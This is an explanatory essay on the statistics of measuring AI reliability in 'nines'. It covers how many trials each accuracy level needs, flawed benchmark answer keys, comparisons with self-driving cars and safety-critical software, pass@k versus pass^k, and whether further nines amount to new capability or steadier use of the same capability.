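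The conversion from horizons to nines may also fail for rare errors. An agent can extend its 50 percent horizon by learning kinds of task it used to fail every time, but that doesn't reduce its occasional slips on easy work. An agent that misreads one request in a hundred could go from a one-hour horizon to a one-week horizon and still have no more than two nines on a two-minute task.

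## How can anyone tell 99.9 percent from 99.99 percent?

Telling a 99.9 percent accurate system from a 99.99 percent accurate one takes about 5,000 checked trials. Showing that a single system reaches 99.99 percent takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred items, so a developer who has improved a system to 99.99 percent may be unable to prove it with them.

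### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability f, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−nf). That chance drops to 5 percent when nf reaches ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that

f ≤ 3 / n.

If a system's true failure rate were higher than about 3/n, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing n trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It uses the same calculation as the horizon formula, because the number of clean trials needed to show a given accuracy equals the number of steps in a row that a system with that accuracy would complete without failure 5 percent of the time.

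| Accuracy to show | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure | Chance that a system this accurate gets 500 items right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | about 470 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,000 | 95% |

On a 500-item test, a system that is 99.9 percent accurate makes 0.5 errors on average and one that is 99.99 percent accurate makes 0.05, so each will most likely score 100 percent. A perfect score shows only that the error rate is below about 0.6 percent.

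A system that only just meets the standard, with exactly 99.99 percent accuracy, would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only 5 percent of the time. With 99.999 percent accuracy, it would do so 74 percent of the time.

Deciding between just these two accuracy rates takes fewer trials. Suppose a system passes if it makes at most one error in 4,750 trials. A 99.9 percent accurate system has only a 5 percent chance of passing, while a 99.99 percent accurate one has a 92 percent chance. But passing doesn't prove that a system is 99.99 percent accurate, because one at 99.97 percent would also pass more often than not.

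The rival curves for agents' time horizons are hard to tell apart for the same reason. By one estimate, if agents failed only about once in 10,000 attempts, it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to determine which curve was right, compared with the 228 in METR's suite.

### When the answer key is wrong

If 2 percent of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect system scores about 98 percent. On 10,000 items, it would have about 200 answers marked wrong, compared with about 201 for a system that is 99.99 percent accurate and 210 for one that is 99.9 percent accurate. Someone would have to check every answer marked wrong to find the one or ten real mistakes.

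Developers often skip this work. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) describes how models' scores on a benchmark level off, often at 90 to 95 percent. Researchers then blame the remaining errors on the benchmark and move on to a harder one.

To find out how many of those errors were real, Vendrow and colleagues gave several leading models 3,662 questions from 15 older benchmarks. They inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected some answer keys and removed 662 questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise faulty, more than half of them from one benchmark of questions about images.

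The researchers sampled 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then removed 26 and corrected one. These made up 9 percent of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 5 percent. The average number of errors per model on the sample fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent mistakes were due to flaws in the benchmark. Such flaws accounted for 77 percent of apparent mistakes on SVAMP, another set of word problems, but only 10 percent on a test of what pronouns refer to.

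The best model, OpenAI's o1 at its highest setting, made 13 errors on the 2,752 cleaned text questions, or about 99.5 percent accuracy. The models tested were the leading ones in January 2025. Models have improved since then, but the cleaned benchmarks are too small to show how reliable the new ones are. A perfect score on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions shows an error rate of at most 1.1 percent, just short of two nines. A perfect score on all 3,000 cleaned questions would show an error rate of at most 0.1 percent, which is three nines.

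The cleaned keys may still contain mistakes, because nobody inspected the questions where every model agreed with the key, and because people make mistakes too. When Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with another team's for 100 of the mathematics questions, they found one disagreement, in which a human expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

An imperfect checker can still test for four nines. People can review every failure it reports, so false alarms only add review time. Missed errors do more harm, but if the checker misses a fifth of errors at random, the number of clean trials needed rises only from 30,000 to 37,500. A checker with the same blind spots as the system is dangerous because it would report a clean record however many trials the tester ran.

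### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Waymo's driverless cars had covered nearly that distance by June 2026, but a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

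Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a failure rate to within a fraction δ of its value, with 95 percent confidence, a tester has to observe about

(1.96 / δ)²

failures. For a precision of 20 percent, that is 96 failures. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. For a language model with 99.99 percent accuracy, 96 errors would take 960,000 trials.

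Small improvements are even harder to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if self-driving cars had a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they were safer. If the rate were only 5 percent lower, the test would need 215 billion miles.

A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that a fleet of 100 cars is arbitrary. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A fleet that large makes the test feasible, but it puts the cars on public roads before anyone knows how safe they are. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), early use might help the cars improve faster and save more lives overall, but crashes while the technology is immature could cause a backlash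 that stops the industry.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants face stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

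Such software might process ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours. By the same product rule that applies to chains, it could fail on at most about three inputs in a million billion, which is more than 14 nines of reliability.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether engineers could test for a shorter time and extrapolate. As testers removed the first six bugs from one experimental program, its chance of failure per input fell from 98 to 0.08 percent. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because the program would rarely fail by then, just as a nearly perfect model makes few mistakes for its developers to learn from.

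Testing takes much less time for a system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly. If the system receives one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. An AI system that makes a few important decisions a year might be practical to test this way, if its testers could produce enough realistic cases and check the answers. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

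Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argue that developers might achieve such reliability but could not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. A well-run development process and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either does alone, but still far less than these requirements demand.

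Regulators have handled this in two ways. Civil aviation guidelines required good engineering practice and set no numerical limit on software errors. The British nuclear industry instead limited how much it relied on software. In its guidelines, it never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands (four nines), so separate safety mechanisms had to supply any further reliability. About 30,000 realistic test demands could demonstrate four nines.

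Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the reliability testers can show depends on the system and the available evidence. They deny having claimed that nobody could ever show more than four or five nines, which is how some readers understood the 1993 paper. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

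### Shorter tests and their assumptions

Testers can count a more common kind of failure instead. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, to show that they match the human rates. But to draw conclusions about deaths, a tester must assume that crashes are equally deadly whoever is driving. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If a self-driving car's crashes were ten times as deadly, it could match the human crash rate and still kill ten times as many people. The same problem arises if an operator uses an agent's minor rule violations to estimate the risk of a disaster, because nobody knows how many minor violations occur for every disaster.

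Simulation makes long tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very extensive tests feasible, but that the main doubt was now whether the simulator and the software that checks the results could be trusted. Even a billion simulated runs without a failure provide no evidence about how a system would handle a situation that the simulator's designers left out.

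Testers can also concentrate on hard cases. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, in which testers run more tasks than ordinary use would provide, insert errors into the inputs or make tools fail. Suppose that a system can fail only in one kind of situation, which makes up one request in 1,000. About 30 trials of that kind without a failure would show a failure rate of at most 10 percent there, and so at most 0.01 percent overall. Random testing would take about 30,000 trials to show the same thing. But the tester would have to know how common the hard cases are and that the system never fails on the others. Random testing to establish that it never fails on the others would again take about 30,000 trials.

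Engineers can also examine how a system works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof or a careful inspection is evidence that software contains no faults, rather than that it fails less often than some limit. This approach suits a nuclear protection system that may, in principle, be only a few lines of code. Nobody can yet inspect a language model with billions of parameters this way, but engineers may be able to inspect the software around it, such as a program that blocks refunds above $500.

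### Do long chains make better tests?

A tiny difference in accuracy per step becomes a large difference in success over a long chain of steps, so long chains seem to offer an easier test. In 20 runs of 1,000 steps each, a system with 99.9 percent accuracy per step would complete about seven runs on average, and a system with 99.99 percent about 18. With a pass mark of 14 completed runs, either system would get the wrong result in fewer than one in 300 tests.

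But those 20 runs contain 20,000 steps, and 20,000 separate trials would distinguish the two systems at least as well, because the 99.9 percent system would make about 20 errors and the 99.99 percent system about two. Chaining the steps only reduces the number of answers to check, from 20,000 to 20. Even five runs, with four successes needed to pass, would do about as well as the 4,750 separate trials described earlier.

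The saving depends on any error in the run showing up in the final result, but in a running sum, two mistakes can cancel out. An agent may also repair its own mistakes, so its success rate would measure accuracy and recovery together. A user who only wants finished tasks may prefer that measure, but it can't be converted into step accuracy.

Converting results from runs to steps also requires every step to have the same chance of error, regardless of what happened in the other steps. Thirty clean runs of 1,000 steps show that at most about 10 percent of such runs fail. They show an error rate of at most 0.01 percent per step only if the steps count as 30,000 independent trials. If most failures come from misreading the instructions at the start, the tester has in effect run only 30 trials.

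A user who needs 1,000-step tasks can test whole tasks instead of calculating their success rate from per-step accuracy. But showing that at least 99 percent of the tasks succeed would take about 300 runs without a failure, or 300,000 steps.

### When a clean record stops counting

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions about each of 300 documents, and errors on the same document have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for correlated votes, the 100 questions about each document are equivalent to only about nine independent ones. The 30,000 trials are then equivalent to about 2,750 independent trials, which is enough to show nearly three nines instead of four.

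Pan and colleagues analysed California's records of 479 disengagements, when a test car leaves autonomous mode, at four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They found that the failures clustered. After allowing for mileage and trend, the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what independent failures would produce, and Pony AI's was about three times. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall over the period, but once they allowed for the clustering, they could not distinguish the fall from no change.

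Tests can also miss a whole kind of mistake. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time. If one request in 1,000 took this form, those models would make at least 8.5 errors per 10,000 requests on average from this cause alone, which rules out 99.99 percent accuracy. Yet a random sample of 500 requests would have a 61 percent chance of including no such question.

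Users' requests may change as well. People who find that an agent handles short jobs well are likely to give it longer ones, which its clean record doesn't cover.

Each new model also needs new tests, but the next model may arrive before operators finish them. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. An operator who checked 200 outputs a day would have 15,000 results by then, half the number needed to show 99.99 percent reliability. The old results would still be relevant if the new version differed only slightly, but Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that further fixes to a large program can eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

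Continued monitoring could reveal that an update has made a system worse. Suppose accuracy drops from 99.99 to 99.9 percent and the operator still checks 200 outputs a day. The chance of seeing at least two errors within ten days would rise from 2 to 59 percent, so the operator would probably notice the change within a few weeks. An operator who had stopped checking because the earlier version was so reliable would not have this evidence.

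## Is a further nine more capability, or steadier use of the same capability?

A further nine can be either, depending on the length of the task. Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent increases success on a 10-step task from 90 to 99 percent, making the system steadier at something it could already do. On a 1,000-step task, the same change increases success from practically zero to 37 percent, which gives the system a capability it effectively lacked.

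### What each side means by capability

Sinha and colleagues treat long, error-free execution as a capability separate from planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, and from knowing how to do each kind of step. On long puzzles, some models followed the right plan for many steps before they failed. Other researchers took these failures as evidence that the models cannot reason, but Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models knew what to do and made mistakes while doing it.

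Rabanser and colleagues distinguish reliability from capability, which they define as the average success rate. In their view, an agent can be highly capable but unreliable, or less capable but very reliable at the tasks within its range. Perfect accuracy would ensure reliability, but they expect agents to stay far from it because researchers keep making harder benchmarks. In their tests, accuracy rose much faster than reliability.

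Sinha and colleagues argue that fewer slips allow longer tasks. This is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' argument that a higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean steadier behaviour.

The two sides would still score some improvements differently. On a 460-step task, going from 99 to 99.99 percent accuracy per step raises the success rate from 1 to 95 percent. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency would fall from 0.96 to 0.83, because a system that fails almost every time also scores highly on it.

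*CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, uses a looser definition, describing agents as "capable" of solving problems they solve only some of the time. Under this definition, researchers can separate the two kinds of gain by giving an agent the same task repeatedly.

### Success in any try and in every try

If an agent completes a task with probability p on each of k independent attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all succeed is p^k. At p = 0.7 and k = 8, these are 99.99 percent and 6 percent.

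| Success in one try | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 6% |
| 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 92% |
| 99.9% | practically 100% | 99.2% |

Eight tries multiply the number of nines by eight if only one has to succeed, but reduce it by about 0.9 if all eight must.

Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where each customer needs the right result. They contrast this with writing code, where automatic tests can pick out a working program. Without such a test, extra attempts help little. A user who picks one of eight attempts at random still has only a 70 percent chance of getting a right one. Critics such as Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, object to pass@k for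 this reason.

To estimate both measures, Yao and colleagues run each task more than k times, then count the possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeds and those in which at least one does. If an agent succeeds in six runs out of eight, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs (54 percent), and at least one succeeds in 27 of them (96 percent). They average the results over all tasks.

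### How much steadiness alone would gain

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which brings the two measures closer together than the formulas imply. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 45 tasks from the audits of six invented companies. In each task, an agent had to search the client's files, check the recorded amounts against the evidence and fill in a spreadsheet called a workpaper. The agent passed only if the workpaper met all of the roughly ten applicable criteria. Each model tried each task eight times.

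| Model | One try | Any of eight | All eight | Any of eight, if tasks were equally hard | All eight, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% | 99.99% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% | 99% | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 20 of the tasks on all eight tries, 19 on some tries, and six on none. Of its 111 failed attempts, 63 were on tasks it sometimes passed. If it had passed those tasks every time, its score for a single try would have risen from 69 to 87 percent. Its failures would have fallen by 57 percent, a little over a third of a nine. To improve further, it would have had to pass tasks it failed on all eight tries. GPT-6 Astra was much less accurate, but the share of its failures on tasks it sometimes passed was also 57 percent.

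The boundary between the two kinds of failure is blurred. An agent with a 5 percent chance of passing a task would fail all eight tries about two-thirds of the time, so more tries would move some tasks from "never" to "sometimes". An occasional pass also doesn't prove that an agent understands the work. Auditors who reviewed the results found that agents sometimes checked customers' payments against a report prepared by the client when they should have used a bank statement. An agent that sometimes happens to open the bank statement may need to learn what counts as good evidence before it can pass every time.

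An all-of-eight score also describes an unusual situation, in which someone gives an agent the same task eight times. If a firm gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight different tasks chosen at random from the same mix, the agent would complete all eight only about 5 percent of the time. That figure is the average success rate raised to the eighth power, so steadiness on individual tasks doesn't affect it. Steadiness helps when the firm can learn which tasks the agent always completes and give it only those.

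*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, tries to isolate consistency by dividing the all-of-k score by the success rate for one try. With eight tries on the audit tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 has a ratio of 0.64 and GPT-6 Astra 0.31. But the ratio depends partly on accuracy. If all tasks were equally hard and each try succeeded with probability p, the ratio would be p^(k − 1). For three tries, that is 0.49 at 70 percent accuracy and 0.81 at 90 percent.

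### One improvement with two effects

The same change can make one model steadier and extend the range of tasks another can do. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting app. An agent passed only if it left the app's database exactly as required, which took about 25 changes on average. The researchers then let the agents write code that could make many tool calls at once, which reduced the average number of separate calls per task from 60 to 16.

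| Model | Any of three tries, without and with code | All three tries, without and with code |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 87.6% → 88.7% | 58.8% → 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% → 87.3% | 57.6% → 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% → 92.6% | 50.8% → 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.7% → 82.4% | 22.0% → 40.5% |

With code, the number of tasks Kimi-K3 passed at least once hardly rose, but it passed more tasks in all three tries. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained about equally on both measures, so code also helped it pass tasks it had failed in all three tries without code. Most of the published percentages with code are based on 284 tasks rather than 323, so some of these gains may come from a different mix of tasks.

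The results without code also support Rabanser and colleagues' view that steadiness is partly separate from capability. Claude Opus 4.8 passed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.5 in at least one of three tries, but clearly fewer in all three. If each model's chance of passing were the same on every task, the two measures would always rank the models in the same order.

### Which scale shows the size of a gain?

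Percentage points, log-odds and horizon length all rise with step accuracy, so they rank systems in the same order for a given kind of step. However, the size of an improvement depends on which measure is used.

| Step accuracy | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 90% | 40 | 2.20 | 1 → 6.6 steps |
| 90% → 99% | 9 | 2.40 | 6.6 → 69 steps |
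| 99% → 99.9% | 0.9 | 2.31 | 69 → 693 steps |

The first improvement is by far the largest in percentage points, and the last adds by far the most steps to the horizon. All three are about the same size in log-odds.

Suppose a company needs 10,000 separate answers, and each wrong one costs $10 to fix. Going from 50 to 90 percent accuracy saves $40,000, while going from 99 to 99.9 percent saves $900. Percentage points are the right measure here because every avoided error saves the same amount. Someone comparing the two improvements by log-odds would wrongly value them about equally.

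Now suppose the company needs a chain of 500 steps, worth $1,000 if every step is right and nothing otherwise. Raising the accuracy of each step from 50 to 90 percent is worth practically nothing, because the chain still almost never succeeds. Raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent increases the chain's chance of success from 0.7 to 61 percent, which is worth about $600 per attempt.

Horizon length is the right scale for users who have longer tasks to delegate and who benefit in proportion to the length of those tasks. Log-odds are useful for comparing error rates and finding trends, but they reflect the value of an improvement only if each tenfold cut in errors is worth the same to the user.

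### The argument over sudden abilities

AI researchers have already argued about scales in a different setting. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that these apparent jumps in ability came from the researchers' choice of metric.

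Exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. If an answer has ten tokens and errors are independent, the score is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power. As per-token accuracy rises from 50 to 80, 90 and 99 percent, the score rises from 0.1 to 11, 35 and 90 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to make an answer right, and found smooth improvement.

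The audit results show the same effect in current models. Gemini 3.8 Flash met 87.9 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.8 percent. Their pass rates were much further apart, at 27.5 and 69.2 percent of attempts. With ten criteria per workpaper and independent errors, the product rule would give pass rates of 27 and 65 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues warn that scoring whole answers can make steady progress look sudden. Sinha and colleagues use almost the same formula to warn that scoring single steps can make large gains look small. The 42-point gap matters to a firm that needs a whole workpaper to be right, however smoothly the accuracy on each criterion improved.

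Several replies question the smoother metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 is only one token from correct but off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that edit distance is only weakly related to exact match on a word-unscrambling task, and argues that exact match is probably what people want.

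Schaeffer and colleagues had also used the Brier score, summed over all the options of a multiple-choice question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) shows that this score can improve even when a model has not learnt to connect questions with answers. On four-option questions with the right answers spread evenly, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5. A model that gives every option 25 percent gets a better (lower) score of 0.75.

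Other evidence suggests that some jumps are real. The 2022 paper had already tested three tasks with metrics that give partial credit and still found sudden gains. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produces. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside models during training. Changing to log-odds therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth trend, and a forecast of further nines that assumes a smooth trend could miss a real jump.

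### Where a further nine adds little

Further nines on routine steps don't help with a step the system usually fails. Suppose a task has 500 routine steps and one hard step that succeeds 20 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent accuracy on each routine step, the system completes 12 percent of such tasks, and at 99.99 percent it completes 19 percent. Perfect accuracy on the routine steps would raise this only to 20 percent.

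A hard task may become feasible if someone can break it into easy steps. MAKER completed more than a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi this way, but its prompt supplied the strategy, and finding a good breakdown can be the hard step. Sinha and colleagues call progress on their running-sum task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where an agent chooses among many actions and its accuracy can vary with the plan it follows. In Zheng and colleagues' test, writing code raised average success by 10.6 percentage points on tasks that involved filtering data by several conditions, and by 7.6 points on tasks that needed exact judgments about limits, such as capacity or availability.

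Failures outside the model can also hide the benefit of a further nine. Suppose each step needs both a right decision from the model and a working tool, and the tool fails once in 1,000 uses. Improving the model from 99.99 to 99.999 percent then reduces the total error rate only from 0.110 to 0.101 percent. The 50 percent horizon grows from 630 steps to 686, whereas it would grow tenfold if the tool never failed.

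If tool failures are brief, independent and visible to the agent, one retry reduces them to about one in a million. Retrying does not help when a database returns an outdated record without warning. Failures of this kind can also distort benchmarks, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* examines how infrastructure affects coding tests.

When a reliable checker can pick out a successful attempt and failures do no harm, a further nine saves little computing. A system that succeeds 99 percent of the time needs 1.01 attempts on average, and one that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time needs 1.001. Going from 1 to 10 percent saves far more, because it cuts the average from 100 attempts to 10.

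The checker has to be very good, though. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones, and the user keeps the first answer it accepts. If the model is right 1 percent of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. At 90 percent accuracy about one in 900 is wrong, and at 99 percent about one in 10,000, so the model's further nine also cuts errors among accepted answers roughly tenfold. Auditing doesn't yet have a good automatic checker. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 correct workpapers that someone else had filled in, the share that passed rose from 29 to only 62 percent.

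People can also do the checking. Rabanser and colleagues say coding assistants are widely used, despite their imperfect reliability, because programmers review their suggestions. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful when someone reviews its work but unacceptable when it works alone.

In some work, steadiness is a drawback. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is not much use. Users can get more variety by raising the temperature setting, though this usually makes the output less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues add that training a model for consistency may discourage the exploration it needs to find new strategies, so developers who pursue steadiness too early could end up with a less capable model.
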